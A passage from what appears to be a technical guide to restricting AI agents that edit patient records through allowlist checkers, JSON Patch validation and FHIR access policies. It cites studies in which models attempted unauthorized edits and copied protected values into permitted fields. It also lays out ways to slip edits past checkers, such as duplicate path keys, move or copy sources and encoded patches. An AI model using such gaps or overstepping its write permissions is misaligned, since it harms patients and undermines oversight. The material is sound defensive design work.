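The last row follows from a rule that any patch which isn't a group of fields replaces the entire document. A checker should refuse such patches outright.

Some programming languages make it hard to tell a null field from an absent one. Sahin and Arcuri explain that Java programs usually load a message into an object with a fixed set of fields, where fields the sender omitted and fields the sender set to null both end up as null. A checker written this way could miss a deletion or mistake every absent field for a deletion. The 36 interfaces they tested had no faults of this kind, but few of them used PATCH.

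Lists are a bigger problem for patient records. A merge patch can't change one item in a list, so the agent has to send the whole list again:

```json
{
  "telecom": [
    { "use": "work", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 6473" },
    { "use": "mobile", "system": "phone", "value": "(03) 5555 0199" }
  ]
}
```

If the agent sends a merge patch with only the mobile entry, the system deletes the work number. The patch names a permitted field and contains no null, so the checker can detect the deletion only by comparing the new list with the stored one. FHIR Release 5 also doesn't include merge patch among its patch formats, so a clinic using it would need software to translate the patches.

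### JSON Patch and FHIRPath Patch

JSON Patch is a list of operations, each with the path of the value it affects. Bryan and Nottingham (2013), in *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Patch*, define six:

| Operation | Effect | What a checker must allow for |
|---|---|---|
| add | Adds a field, or inserts an item in a list | Overwrites the field if it already exists |
| remove | Deletes a value | Later items in a list move up one place |
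| replace | Puts a new value in place of an existing one | Can replace a whole group of fields at once |
| move | Takes a value from one path and puts it at another | Deletes the value at the first path |
| copy | Copies a value from one path to another | Can put a private value in a more widely visible field |
| test | Compares a value with an expected one | Changes nothing, but cancels the patch if the values differ |

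The phone number change needs a single replace operation, and a test makes it safer:

```json
[
  { "op": "test", "path": "/telecom/1/value", "value": "(03) 3410 5613" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/telecom/1/value", "value": "(03) 5555 0199" }
]
```

The system changes only fields named in the operations. The test guards against changes in the order of the list. If a clerk has just added a home number at the top, the second entry is now the work number, and a replace operation alone would overwrite it. With the test, the patch fails, and the record stays as it was because JSON Patch applies either every operation or none.

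The checker can read the affected paths from the patch itself, but it has to read all of them. A move operation has two, "path" and "from". If the agent moves /birthDate to /telecom/1/value, a checker that reads only "path" will allow the edit because /telecom/1/value is a permitted field, and the patient's birth date will be removed from /birthDate.

The add operation can also erase existing data. *RESTful API*, the software company Edenlab's documentation for its FHIR server, has an example that adds a home address by first adding an empty address list and then adding the address to it. If the patient already had addresses, the first step would erase them all. The front-desk agent can do most of its work with test, replace, and add at the end of a list, so the checker could refuse everything else.

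A patch may also arrive encoded. HL7 has a trial feature that puts a JSON Patch inside a batch of edits as base64, which encodes data as a string of letters and digits. HL7's example sets a patient's active field to false, but the encoded string doesn't contain the word "active", so the checker has to decode such patches or refuse them.

FHIRPath Patch is HL7's own format, still in trial use. It locates a value by a FHIRPath expression, which can select a list item by its content:

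```json
{
  "resourceType": "Parameters",
  "parameter": [{
    "name": "operation",
    "part": [
      { "name": "type", "valueCode": "replace" },
      { "name": "path", "valueString": "Patient.telecom.where(use = 'mobile').value" },
      { "name": "value", "valueString": "(03) 5555 0199" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

This edit finds the mobile number wherever it is in the list. HL7 defines five operations: add, insert, delete, replace and move. HL7's *valueset patch operation*, from a December 2025 draft of the next release, keeps the same five. They are safer than their JSON Patch counterparts in two ways. A move stays within one list, so it can't put a birth date into a phone field, and an add fails if the field can hold only one value and already has one. As with JSON Patch, fields that the patch doesn't name stay as they are. HL7 also requires an error if no value matches the path, except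 for deletions. But there is no test operation, so the version check, which HL7 requires on any server that supports PATCH, has to protect against concurrent edits. The checker also has to do more work, because it must evaluate the path on the stored record to find out which value it selects.

With either format, HL7 makes the server responsible for ensuring that a patch doesn't leave the record's human-readable summary clinically unsafe. HL7 suggests that the server regenerate or delete the summary, or reject the patch. The agent therefore doesn't need permission to edit the summary.

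### Field masks

A field mask is a list of the fields that the caller wants to update, sent along with the new data. In Google's *Field masks*, its purpose is to let the service ignore everything else, even if the caller sends new values. A new mobile number for the sales contact might look like this:

```json
{
  "contact": {
    "name": "contacts/27",
    "mobile_phone": "555 0199",
    "account": "accounts/12"
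  },
  "update_mask": "mobile_phone"
}
```

The agent's edit also lists the contact under a different customer account, but the mask doesn't include that field, so the service ignores that change. A checker can compare the mask directly with the allowlist.

The mask no longer protects other fields if the agent uses the wildcard "*", which Google defines as full replacement. With "*" in the example above, the service would move the contact to the other account and clear the last name and business phone. It would also clear any field that the company had added since the agent's developers last checked the record's fields. Google advises callers to name the fields explicitly.

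Leaving the mask out is just as risky, because systems handle a missing mask in different ways. Under Google's guidance, services should update only the fields that have a value in the message. But the interface documented in Google Cloud's *google.cloud.apigateway v1.types.UpdateApiRequest* overwrites all fields when there is no mask. Software libraries also differ in how they handle empty masks and wildcards, according to comments in a copy of Google's source code at PGXN, a site that distributes database extensions. A checker should refuse an edit with a missing, empty or wildcard mask.

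Even a precise mask can allow more changes than intended. Under Google's guidance, a mask can't select one item in a list, so a mask for telecom covers every phone number. Google also describes an option called allow_missing, which creates the record if it doesn't exist. When the service creates a record this way, it ignores the mask and saves every field in the message, so the agent shouldn't be able to turn this option on.

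### Narrow tools

The agent doesn't have to write the edit at all. A narrow tool does one job, and the model supplies only the values that vary:

```json
{
  "tool": "change_mobile_number",
  "arguments": { "number": "(03) 5555 0199" }
}
```

The tool accepts only a phone number, so the model can't add or leave out a field. The tool's code takes the patient's identifier from the sign-in system, finds the mobile entry and sends the edit with a version check. If the patient has two mobile numbers, the code can pass the request to a clerk instead of letting the model guess.

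A specialized tool helps more when the record is more complex. To record a blood pressure with such a tool, the model supplies only the upper and lower readings. The tool can fill in the patient, the units, the time and the code for the type of measurement. With a general tool for creating records, the model would have to write all of these and could get any of them wrong.

Narrow tools also suit edits that trigger other events. Google advises using ordinary updates only to change data, and separate methods for changes of state and anything with side effects. Cancelling a visit changes its state and frees the slot for another patient. A cancel_appointment tool with no status argument can't mark the visit as fulfilled.

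The drawback is that developers must write and maintain a tool for each task, and the tool's code can contain the same mistakes as the agent. If change_mobile_number reads a filtered record that lacks the patient's name and sends it back with PUT, it will erase the name every time. The checker should therefore examine both the model's call to the tool and the tool's request to the record system.

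### Which form to use

The agent and the record system don't have to use the same form, because the program between them can translate. For the front desk's common tasks, narrow tools whose code sends JSON Patch with a version check work best. The model then controls very little, and the checker gets an explicit list of paths to compare with the allowlist. For tasks too rare to justify their own tool, the agent can write the JSON Patch itself. FHIRPath Patch is better where lists often change order, as long as the checker can evaluate its expressions.

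Merge patch works well for flat records such as sales contacts, because the patches are short and staff can easily read them in a log. Field masks make sense on systems that already support them, because the checker can read the list of fields directly from the mask.

Full replacement is useful for restoring an earlier version of a damaged record, because nothing from the damaged version remains. For everyday edits, the main reason to use it is that some systems accept nothing else. In that case, ordinary code should read the complete record, apply the agent's patch and send the result with an If-Match header. The model then doesn't have to copy the fields it isn't changing.

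## Checking an edit against the list

The checker examines each edit after the agent submits it and before the record system saves anything. For a JSON Patch, it works through nine steps:

1. Parse the edit, and refuse it if any part is malformed or ambiguous.
2. Normalize the paths, so that each field has a single spelling.
3. Match the resource type, the record, the operation, and every path and value against the allowlist.
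4. Check the source as well as the target of each copy and move.
5. Apply the edit to a temporary copy of the stored record.
6. Compare the copy with the stored record, and confirm that the allowlist permits every difference.
7. Validate the copy against the schema, which sets the field names and types, and against the clinic's invariants, which are rules that every saved record must satisfy.
8. Save the whole edit or none of it.
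9. Log the decision and the reason for it.

The program must refuse the edit if any step fails, or if the checker itself crashes, runs out of time or can't load the allowlist. The simplest way to ensure this is to set the decision to "refuse" at the start and change it to "accept" only after step 7 succeeds. If the program catches unexpected errors and carries on, any bug in the checker can let through an edit that should be refused. A lost reply during step 8 needs different handling, because the record system may have saved the edit before the connection failed. The program should read the record again before the agent tells the patient anything.

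Step 6 repeats some of the work of step 3 because the path in a patch doesn't always show everything that changes. When an agent adds a phone number to the end of the list, the patch gives only the path /telecom/-, but the added value is a group of fields that could include an extension. The comparison in step 6 lists each of those nested values separately. It also covers full replacements and merge patches.

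Step 7 catches edits that are harmful even though they touch only permitted fields. FHIR doesn't require a patient to have a phone number, so a patch that removes all of Chalmers's contact details produces a valid record. An invariant that every patient keeps at least one phone number or email address would stop it. Some invariants need both versions of the record. Medplum's *access control*, part of the documentation for a FHIR server, describes rules that can refer to the record before and after an edit. A clinic could use this to let the agent cancel only booked visits:

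```
%before.status = 'booked' and %after.status = 'cancelled'
```

### Parsing and normalizing

An edit is dangerous if the checker and the record system interpret it differently. JSON discourages repeated field names but doesn't forbid them. Bryan and Nottingham give the example of an operation with two "op" fields, one "add" and one "remove", and note that no standard says how software should handle it. Someone could do the same with paths:

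```json
{
  "op": "replace",
  "path": "/telecom/1/value",
  "path": "/birthDate",
  "value": "1974-12-26"
}
```

If a patch contains the name "path" twice, and the checker keeps the first path while the record system keeps the last, the checker can approve a new phone number while the system changes the birth date. The checker should refuse patches with repeated names. It should also write a new patch from its own parsed version and send that to the record system, so the system never receives text the checker might have misread.

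The same path can also be written in several ways. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Pointer* (Bryan, Zyp and Nottingham, 2013) defines the path format that JSON Patch uses. JSON can represent any character by a code, so `/\u0062irthDate` is the same path as `/birthDate`. Inside a field name, `~1` stands for a slash and `~0` for a tilde, and the checker must decode `~1` before `~0`. List positions can't have leading zeros, so `/telecom/01/value` is an error, though a lenient library might treat `01` as position 1. The empty path means the whole record, while a single slash means a field whose name is empty. FHIR field names contain no slashes or tildes, so a checker for FHIR patches can refuse any path that contains a tilde.

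*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule that a system should authorize a request's exact effect on the receiving system, not its text, because the same text can have a different effect on another version of a record. Its design ties each approval to a starting state, user and policy version, and rejects the request if any of them has changed. Under this rule, a clerk's approval of a cancellation would apply only to the version of the appointment that the clerk saw.

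### Finding the record and saving the edit

An HL7 feature still in trial use lets a program identify a record by a search instead of an identifier. A patch might then go to whichever patient has a certain phone number, who could be a different patient by the time the server runs the search. The checker should refuse such requests, or run the search itself and put the resulting identifier into the edit.

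An edit that covers several records has to change all of them or none. HL7 lets a system send a group of changes as a batch, in which each change succeeds or fails separately, or as a transaction, in which they all succeed or all fail. The checker should examine every change in the group and require a transaction if the changes depend on one another.

The version check from the previous section confirms that the record hasn't changed since the comparison, but the permission may have. Suppose a manager removes an entry from the allowlist while an edit waits for a clerk to confirm it. The record is still at version 23, so the version check passes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that prepares a software release just before somebody revokes its approval. It proposes that the permission must be valid when the system saves the change. If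 approvals are in a separate system, that system can issue a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact edit.

The paper also collects 17 published security advisories from three products in use. In 12 of them, an action went beyond what the approval covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script or a stricter policy. The clinic's checker should therefore repeat steps 3 to 7 after the clerk confirms the edit.

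### Three front-desk edits

In the first edit, the agent changes Chalmers's mobile number with the test and replace operations from the previous section. In the second, it makes the same change and also "corrects" the birth date:

```json
[
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/telecom/1/value", "value": "(03) 5555 0199" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/birthDate", "value": "1974-12-26" }
]
```

In the third, it copies the next of kin's number into the patient's mobile number:

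```json
[
  { "op": "copy", "from": "/contact/0/telecom/0/value", "path": "/telecom/1/value" }
]
```

| Step | New mobile number | Mobile number and birth date | Next of kin's number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse and normalize | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Match against the list | Passes | Refused, because /birthDate isn't listed | Passes, because the target is in telecom |
| Check sources | Passes, because the tested value is in telecom | Not reached | Refused, because the source is in contact |
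| Apply and compare | One value differs, in telecom | Not reached | Not reached |
| Validate | Passes | Not reached | Not reached |
| Save | Version 24 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Log | Accepted | Refused, with the path | Refused, with both paths |

Without the source check, the copy would go through, because the comparison would show only one difference, in a field the agent may change. The clinic's reminders would then go to the next of kin, and an agent that can't read the contact field could read the number in telecom and tell it to whoever is in the conversation. A list that doesn't permit copy operations would block this edit one step earlier.

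### Exact paths, prefixes and wildcards

An allowlist entry can match paths in several ways:

| Entry | Kind of match | Permits a change to | Doesn't permit a change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/status` | Exact | `/status` | Any other path |
| `/telecom` | Prefix | `/telecom/1/value`, `/telecom/0/use` | `/contact/0/telecom/0/value` |
| `/telecom/*/value` | Wildcard | `/telecom/0/value`, `/telecom/1/value` | `/telecom/0/use` |
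| `/telecom/-` | Append | The end of the list, by adding an item | Existing items |

Prefixes are convenient because one entry covers a whole group of fields, but the entry also covers any field that somebody adds to the group later. The checker must compare complete field names. If it compares raw text, an entry for /address also permits changes to /addressHistory. It must also refuse edits above the permitted path. If only /telecom/1/value is on the list, the checker must refuse an edit that replaces all of /telecom, even though the edit includes that value.

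A wildcard should match exactly one part of a path, and preferably only a list position. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses wildcards to divide work among several agents that share a document. One agent may append evidence at /evidence/-, but only a verifier may change /claims/\*/status, so the agent that collects evidence can't mark a claim as verified. The clinic could permit changes to /telecom/\*/value, so that its agent can correct a phone number but can't relabel a work phone as a mobile.

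Fixed list positions don't belong in a standing allowlist. Position 1 is Chalmers's mobile number today, but another patient may have an email address there. Positions can also shift within one patch, because each operation applies to the result of the one before. Health Intersections' *#FHIR and HTTP Patch* (2016) also described a problem with programs that see only part of a record. If the server hides Chalmers's work number from the agent, the mobile number appears to be at position 0, and a patch to that position would overwrite the work number. The post proposed selecting items by a query instead, as FHIRPath Patch now does. These edits are longer, about three to four times the size of the equivalent JSON Patch according to Health Samurai, a company that makes a FHIR server.

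An allowlist can also use queries, for example to permit changes only to the phone number whose use is "mobile". The checker should run the query on the stored record before applying any operation. Otherwise the agent could relabel the work number as mobile in its first operation and change the number itself in its second.

### Refusing a mixed edit or dropping part of it

The edit with the new phone number and the birth date is mixed, because only one of its changes is permitted. The checker can reject the whole edit, or it can remove the birth date and save the new phone number.

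Some business software strips disallowed fields from an edit and saves the rest. Salesforce's *Enforce Security with the stripInaccessible Method* gives an example in which a user submits an account's name and annual revenue but isn't allowed to update the revenue. The code saves the name, drops the revenue and raises no error. The developer can check which fields were removed, but the check is optional. Salesforce recommends the method for "graceful degradation", and it works well for a screen that should hide a column from some users.

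It works badly for agents. Suppose the sales agent records a 10% discount and sets NextStep to "Send contract with the 10% discount". The discount field isn't on the list, so a checker that strips saves only the note, and a salesperson then reads about a discount that nobody approved. With JSON Patch, stripping can even damage a field that the agent had no intention of changing. Suppose a clinic lets its agent change numbers but not delete them, and the agent sends this patch:

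```json
[
  { "op": "remove", "path": "/telecom/0" },
  { "op": "replace", "path": "/telecom/0/value", "value": "(03) 5555 0199" }
]
```

The removal would move the mobile number up to position 0, where the second operation would change it. If the checker strips the removal, the mobile number stays at position 1 and the second operation overwrites the work number.

Silent changes also cause problems later. FHIR's guidance warns that servers that alter submitted data invalidate digital signatures. It also warns that they complicate workflows, because a program that assumes it knows the current record may overwrite what the server stored.

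The developers of Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of computers, faced a similar choice over misspelled and repeated fields. According to *Server Side Unknown Field Validation* (2021), the server ignored fields it didn't recognize in one common kind of patch. The proposal added three settings: Strict refuses a request with misspelled or repeated fields, Warn accepts it and reports the problem, and Ignore skips the check. The developers made the check optional so that existing programs would keep working. The main command-line tool now uses Strict by default, while background programs called controllers use Warn, according to Kubernetes (2023). A new agent has no older programs to accommodate, so its checker can be strict from the start.

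Rejecting the whole edit is the better rule for records. A forbidden change may also be a sign that somebody has manipulated the agent, and in that case the permitted half of the edit is suspect too. The cost is an extra round trip, because the agent has to submit the permitted part again. The error message should make that easy:

```json
{
  "saved": false,
  "refused": [
    { "op": "replace", "path": "/birthDate", "reason": "not on the allowlist" }
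  ],
  "next": "Submit the phone number by itself. Pass the birth date to staff."
}
```

The refusal message must make clear that nothing was saved, and it shouldn't contain the current value of a field that the agent can't read. The system should also limit retries. In PatchBoard, agents receive the reasons for recent refusals with their next task, and the software counts consecutive invalid patches, edits that change nothing, and reversions to an earlier state. At a set threshold, it can stop that line of work or call in a verifier. The clinic's system could similarly pass the conversation to a clerk after two or three refusals.

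### PatchOptic

The source check in step 4 needs its own set of permitted paths. Bai and Cai (2026), in *PatchOptic for Shared-State LLM Workflows with Projected Views and Verified Structured Updates*, define an agent's authority by three regions, each of which is a set of paths:

- R, the read region, contains the fields the agent may see.
- W, the write region, contains the fields it may change.
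- P, the patch-source region, contains the fields whose current values a patch may use. It must be part of R.

A path covers everything below it. If `a ≼ b` means that path a is the same as path b or a prefix of it, a patch stays within its authority when these conditions are met:

```
for every target t:                        w ≼ t for some w in W
for every source s of copy, move or test:  p ≼ s for some p in P
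for every source s of move:                w ≼ s for some w in W
```

A move has to meet the last condition because it deletes the value at its source. The test operation is included because its result reveals information. An agent that can't see Chalmers's birth date could test one date after another until a patch succeeded.

For the front-desk agent, W would be /telecom and /address. R could also include /name, so the agent can address the patient by name, but P would leave it out. Copying the next of kin's number fails because /contact isn't in P. Bai and Cai's simpler prototype uses the same region for P and R. It also checks the schema, the invariants and the phase (whether the work has reached the stage at which the change is allowed). In one of their test cases, an agent approved a marketing campaign and scheduled its delivery in a single patch, before the workflow permitted it.

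The regions can also be compared before any agent runs. If an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, each of the second agent's regions must lie within the first agent's corresponding region. Two agents can work in either order if their write regions don't overlap, neither reads what the other writes, and nothing else about their work depends on the order.

### What PatchBench found

Bai and Cai tested the design on PatchBench, a set of 46 cases they wrote by hand. The cases cover finance, marketing, medicine, science, software and customer support. The correct outcome is to save the edit in 22 cases and refuse it in the other 24. Two models, GPT-5-mini and the much weaker Mistral 7B, attempted every case ten times under each of six settings, for 5,520 runs in total. The settings differed in what the model could see and what the software checked.

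A leak in these tests is a saved output that reveals a protected value. Unsafe accepts are accepted changes outside the permitted fields or phase, given as an average per 46-case round. The last column comes from a separate test without a model, in which Bai and Cai submitted nine fixed patches that used hidden fields as sources.

| Setting | Leaks, GPT-5-mini | Leaks, Mistral 7B | Unsafe accepts, GPT-5-mini | Unsafe accepts, Mistral 7B | Hidden-source patches accepted |
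|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 31.5% | 23.9% | 3.1 | 9.0 | 9 of 9 |
| Schema check only | 25.9% | 19.6% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 9 of 9 |
| Phase and write-path checks | 28.3% | 19.6% | 0 | 0 | 8 of 9 |
| Limited view, no checks on authority | 0.7% | 0% | 3.1 | 8.0 | 9 of 9 |
| Full view, all checks | 27.6% | 19.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |
| Limited view, all checks (PatchOptic) | 0.2% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 of 9 |

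The zeros for unsafe accepts mainly confirm that the software enforces its own rules, because Bai and Cai counted unsafe accepts only in cases where a checking setting had reported a violation. The other rows are more informative because they show how often models attempt forbidden changes when nothing stops them. The hidden-source test is the best evidence for step 4, since ordinary checks on the phase and the write paths let eight of the nine patches through.

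Checking edits did almost nothing to prevent leaks. When GPT-5-mini could see the whole record, it still leaked in 27.6% of runs with every check in place. The model had read the protected value and typed it into a permitted field as ordinary text, which checks on paths and sources can't detect. The front-desk agent could do the same with the next of kin's number, using a replace operation on telecom, so the clinic also has to limit what the agent may read.

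GPT-5-mini's saved outputs were about as good with PatchOptic, which limits what the model sees, as without any controls (0.927 and 0.925 on a scale from 0 to 1). The model also used 11% to 13% fewer tokens than in the settings that showed it everything. Mistral's score fell from 0.862 to 0.837 when a limited view was the only control. GPT-5-mini also judged quality and leaks, so small differences in these scores mean little.

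The 24 cases that should have ended in refusal show the limits of the method. With Mistral, the full checker blocked six of them per round, and PatchOptic blocked only three. Most of the rest went through because the model's patch met the formal rules. When the model could see everything, nine of the wrongly accepted outputs per round contained an exact protected value. With PatchOptic none did, but the model often invented a replacement value, which the checker saved.

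### PatchBoard and its injected faults

PatchBoard tests the checker more directly, by feeding it bad edits on purpose. Zhang and colleagues built it for teams of agents that cooperate by editing a shared JSON document instead of sending each other messages. An ordinary program called the kernel is the only one that can change the document. It decides by this formula:

```
S' = Apply(S, Δ)

Accept = Syntax(Δ) ∧ Auth(Δ, W) ∧ (S' ≠ ⊥) ∧ Valid(S') ∧ Inv(S, Δ, S')
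```

S is the current document, Δ is the proposed patch, and S' is a temporary copy with the patch applied. The symbol ∧ means "and", so all five conditions must be true. The patch must be well formed, every path it targets must be among the agent's write permissions, W, and it must apply without an error, written as ⊥. S' must then fit the schema, and the invariants must hold. The invariants take S, Δ and S' as inputs, so they can restrict how a value changes as well as what it becomes. The formula has no separate condition for the source of a copied value, but PatchBoard allows only a few operations. Agents can add, replace and test values, and removal is off by default.

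The kernel logs each accepted patch with the agent's name, the event that triggered it, and fingerprints of what the agent saw and of the resulting document. When it refuses a patch, it logs the condition that failed. Anyone with the starting document can replay the accepted patches and reconstruct every later state without running the models again. A clinic could use such a log to trace a wrong phone number to one edit. But the log would contain patient data, including data from refused edits, so it would need access limits and its own deletion date.

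For the fault test, Zhang and colleagues injected 200 faults of each type into PatchBoard and into two simpler systems. In both of these, the agents also shared a document, called a blackboard, and one of the two gave it a JSON structure. The first four rows show the share of faults that got into the saved document, and the last row shows the share of endless loops that the system stopped:

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Structured blackboard | PatchBoard |
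|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Wrong path or type | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Unauthorized write | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| False claim | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Loop stopped | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Structure alone removed most of the malformed edits but few of the unauthorized ones, which are usually well formed. The zeros in the PatchBoard column come from 200 attempts each, so the true rates could be as high as about 2%. But for a program that follows fixed rules, the variety of attempts matters more than their number. For example, 200 similar unauthorized writes would not reveal a mistake in how the kernel handles repeated field names.

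False claims still passed 43% of the time, because a false statement can have the right type and be in the right field. A separate test on 240 questions suggests the same limitation. PatchBoard answered about as accurately as two other systems, and one of them, Flock, made fewer unsupported claims than PatchBoard did. A wrong phone number in telecom also passes the nine steps.

Strict checks didn't prevent agents from finishing their work. On 630 runs of simulated household tasks, PatchBoard succeeded 84.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for Flock and 30.8% for LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents. But the systems differ in many ways, and limiting what each agent saw contributed about as much to PatchBoard's success as checking the patches did. A language model wrote PatchBoard's permissions at the start of each task, and the kernel confirmed only that they were well formed,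 so it would have enforced permissions that were too broad. PatchOptic has the same weakness with lists that people write.

### From test documents to live records

Both sets of tests used synthetic documents that changed only through the software under test. The results are good evidence that a short program can reliably enforce a list of paths, and the comparison works the same way on a patient record. But they apply to a live system only if all the agent's edits go through the checker and the record system saves exactly what the checker approved. PatchBench has seven medical cases, but none involves a working hospital system. Bai and Cai note that production systems may need the same checks on database updates, file edits and tool calls.

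HL7 doesn't require a server to save exactly what it receives. The server may merge the edit with existing content, apply business rules or drop values it doesn't support. The temporary copy in step 5 is therefore a prediction, and the program should compare it with the record the server actually stored. It can request that record in the reply by adding a header to the edit:

```
Prefer: return=representation
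```

If the stored record differs from the temporary copy in anything except housekeeping fields such as the version number, the program should alert staff and block the agent from editing that record again until someone has looked at it. A server that alters an edit should either return the stored record unprompted or leave the version label out of its reply. If a server that normally sends the label leaves it out, the program therefore has reason to read the record again.

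## Enforcing the list in health record systems

A clinic can enforce parts of its allowlist in five places. A SMART scope is a permission that a program receives when it signs in to the record system. An access policy is a set of rules inside the FHIR server. The Permission resource is HL7's draft format for writing such rules in a standard way. CDS Hooks is a standard for showing suggestions to clinicians, who accept or reject them. A gateway is a program between the agent and the server, and it can run the checker described above. Only the gateway can enforce the whole list:

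| Place | Limits the resource type? | Limits the operation? | Limits the field? | Limits the new value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART scope | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Access policy (Medplum) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a denylist | Yes |
| Permission resource | Yes | Yes | Only fields to hide from a reader | No |
| CDS Hooks suggestion | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides | A person decides |
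| Gateway with the checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### SMART scopes

SMART on FHIR is HL7's method for connecting outside programs to health records. It uses OAuth, a web standard that gives a program limited access without sharing the user's password. The program requests scopes, the server grants some or all of them, and the program receives an access token to send with each call.

Version 2, which HL7's *SMART App Launch* defines, builds each scope from a prefix for whose data it covers, a resource type, and letters for the permitted operations: c for create, r for read, u for update, d for delete and s for search. The front-desk agent could ask for these:

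```
launch/patient patient/Patient.ru patient/Appointment.rus
```

The first scope asks the server to select a patient at sign-in, and the prefix `patient/` limits the other two to that patient. This is a good way to enforce the fifth step of the clinic's procedure, whose records the agent may change. But the scopes stop at the resource type:

| Edit | Clinic's allowlist | Scopes |
|---|---|---|
| Change Chalmers's mobile number | Permits | Permit |
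| Change Chalmers's birth date | Refuses | Permit |
| Change the next of kin's number | Refuses | Permit |
| Cancel Chalmers's visit | Permits | Permit |
| Mark the visit as fulfilled | Refuses | Permit |
| Delete the visit | Refuses | Refuse |
| Cancel another patient's visit | Refuses | Refuse |

In a similar example from HL7, a program that only adds blood pressure readings needs the scope `patient/Observation.c`, which also lets it add any other kind of observation.

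Version 2 scopes can end with a search filter, such as `patient/Appointment.rus?status=booked`. This filter blocks the agent from past visits, but the agent can still change the time of a booked visit or mark it as fulfilled. The clinic should test how its server applies the filter to edits. If the server checks the edited appointment as well as the stored one, it will reject every cancellation, because a cancelled visit no longer has the status "booked". HL7 classes some of the more complex filters as experimental.

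Wildcards undo deny by default, because a scope such as `patient/*.cruds` covers every resource type the server offers, including types it adds later. The `.write` scopes from version 1 are also broader than they look, because they translate to create, update and delete.

The server may also grant different scopes from the ones the program requested. In one of HL7's examples, a program asks for access to allergies and receives access to all of a patient's data. If the letters in a requested scope are out of order, the server may substitute its own default scopes. The agent's program should therefore check the granted scopes and stop if they are broader than those it requested.

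A scope can't give a program more access than the user has or, when no user is involved, than the program's own account has. SMART doesn't define how to write these underlying permissions, so any limit on fields has to come from the server's own rules or from a gateway.

### Access policies inside the server

FHIR servers each have their own format for these rules. Medplum's is one of the more detailed, and its documentation includes field limits. In the format that Medplum's *Access Policies* describes, a first attempt at a policy for the front-desk agent might be:

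```json
{
  "resourceType": "AccessPolicy",
  "name": "Front-desk agent",
  "resource": [
    {
      "resourceType": "Patient",
      "criteria": "Patient?_compartment=%patient",
      "interaction": ["read", "update"],
      "hiddenFields": ["contact"],
      "readonlyFields": ["identifier", "active", "name", "gender", "birthDate", "link"]
    },
    {
      "resourceType": "Appointment",
      "criteria": "Appointment?_compartment=%patient",
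      "interaction": ["read", "search", "update"],
      "readonlyFields": ["start", "end", "participant"],
      "writeConstraint": [{
        "language": "text/fhirpath",
        "expression": "%before.status = 'booked' and %after.status = 'cancelled'"
      }]
    }
  ]
}
```

The criteria limit the agent to one patient's records. The agent can read but not change the patient's name and birth date, and it can't read or change the next of kin's details because they are in a hidden field. The write constraint from the previous section lets the agent cancel only booked visits. Because the policy doesn't include "create", the agent can't create a patient by sending an edit to an identifier that doesn't exist.

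This policy is an allowlist for resource types and operations but a denylist for fields, because the agent can change any field that the policy doesn't name. Medplum's *AccessPolicy*, the format's reference page, lists settings for hidden and read-only fields but none for writable ones. Under the policy above, the agent can change seven fields in the patient record that aren't on the clinic's list, including one that records whether the patient has died. It can also change the reason for a cancellation, which can affect fees.

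The clinic can get close to an allowlist by marking every other field read-only. For Patient, it must name 22 of the 24 top-level fields and extend the list whenever a new version of FHIR adds one. A write constraint could in principle compare everything outside telecom and address before and after the edit, but the expression would be hard to read and test, and Medplum advises keeping such expressions simple. The checker's comparison of the two versions is a better way to catch changes to those fields.

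Medplum's *Access Control Decision Guide* describes several ways in which a policy can permit more than its authors expect:

- Permissions from several policies add up. If the agent's account already has a broad policy, adding a strict one removes nothing.
- When two rules cover the same resource, the first matching rule sets the field limits and write constraints, so the order of the rules matters.
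- An account without a policy can have broad access.
- The server may not enforce every combination of SMART letters. Medplum recommends setting the permitted operations in the policy instead.
- A program that the server triggers after an edit can't refuse that edit, because the server has already saved it.

The clinic should also test what happens when the agent tries to change a read-only field. According to Medplum's documentation, editing a read-only resource type returns an error. When only one field is read-only, a server might reject the whole edit, or it might drop the change to that field and save the rest, which causes the problems with mixed edits described earlier.

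Defaults differ on other servers. Simplifier's *Permissions (AccessPolicy)* describes Firely's access policies as a filter on SMART scopes. If no policy refers to a user, that user receives the requested scopes unfiltered, so an agent with no assigned policy gets more access than one with a strict policy. According to OctoFHIR's *Access Policies*, the administrator chooses whether its server denies or allows requests that match no policy. The clinic should choose "deny" and confirm the setting with a test account that has no policy.

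### The Permission resource

A policy written for Medplum doesn't work on another vendor's server. HL7's Permission resource is meant to solve this by expressing access rules in FHIR itself. According to HL7's *Data Access Policies*, a rule can permit or deny an action on a resource type for a given actor and purpose. The actor can be a device, which could include the front-desk agent. The deny-unless-permit setting makes refusal the default.

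The agent's rule could therefore permit it to update Patient records but couldn't limit the update to the telecom and address fields. The only setting for individual fields lists data that the server must remove before sharing a record. This could hide the next of kin from the agent, much like Medplum's hidden fields. A Permission also has no setting for a field's new value, so it can't distinguish a change to "cancelled" from a change to "fulfilled".

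Few clinics will be able to use the Permission resource soon. It is a trial standard at maturity level 1, near the bottom of HL7's scale. Health Samurai's *The Problem R6 Had to Solve* lists it among about 27 resources that HL7 has moved out of the main standard for the next release because they aren't stable enough to freeze. *MCP Guardrail Patterns for Healthcare AI*, an online demonstration, evaluates a Permission before an agent's edit, but it is a reference implementation, not a production server.

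### Suggestions that a clinician accepts

With CDS Hooks, the record system calls an outside service at set moments, for example when a clinician opens a patient's chart. The service replies with cards, which may include suggestions to create, update or delete records. If the clinician accepts a suggestion, the record system carries it out. An agent behind such a service works at level A2 of the autonomy scale, because a person confirms each edit. HL7's *CDS Hooks* recommends replies within about half a second, so a slow agent would have to prepare its suggestions in advance.

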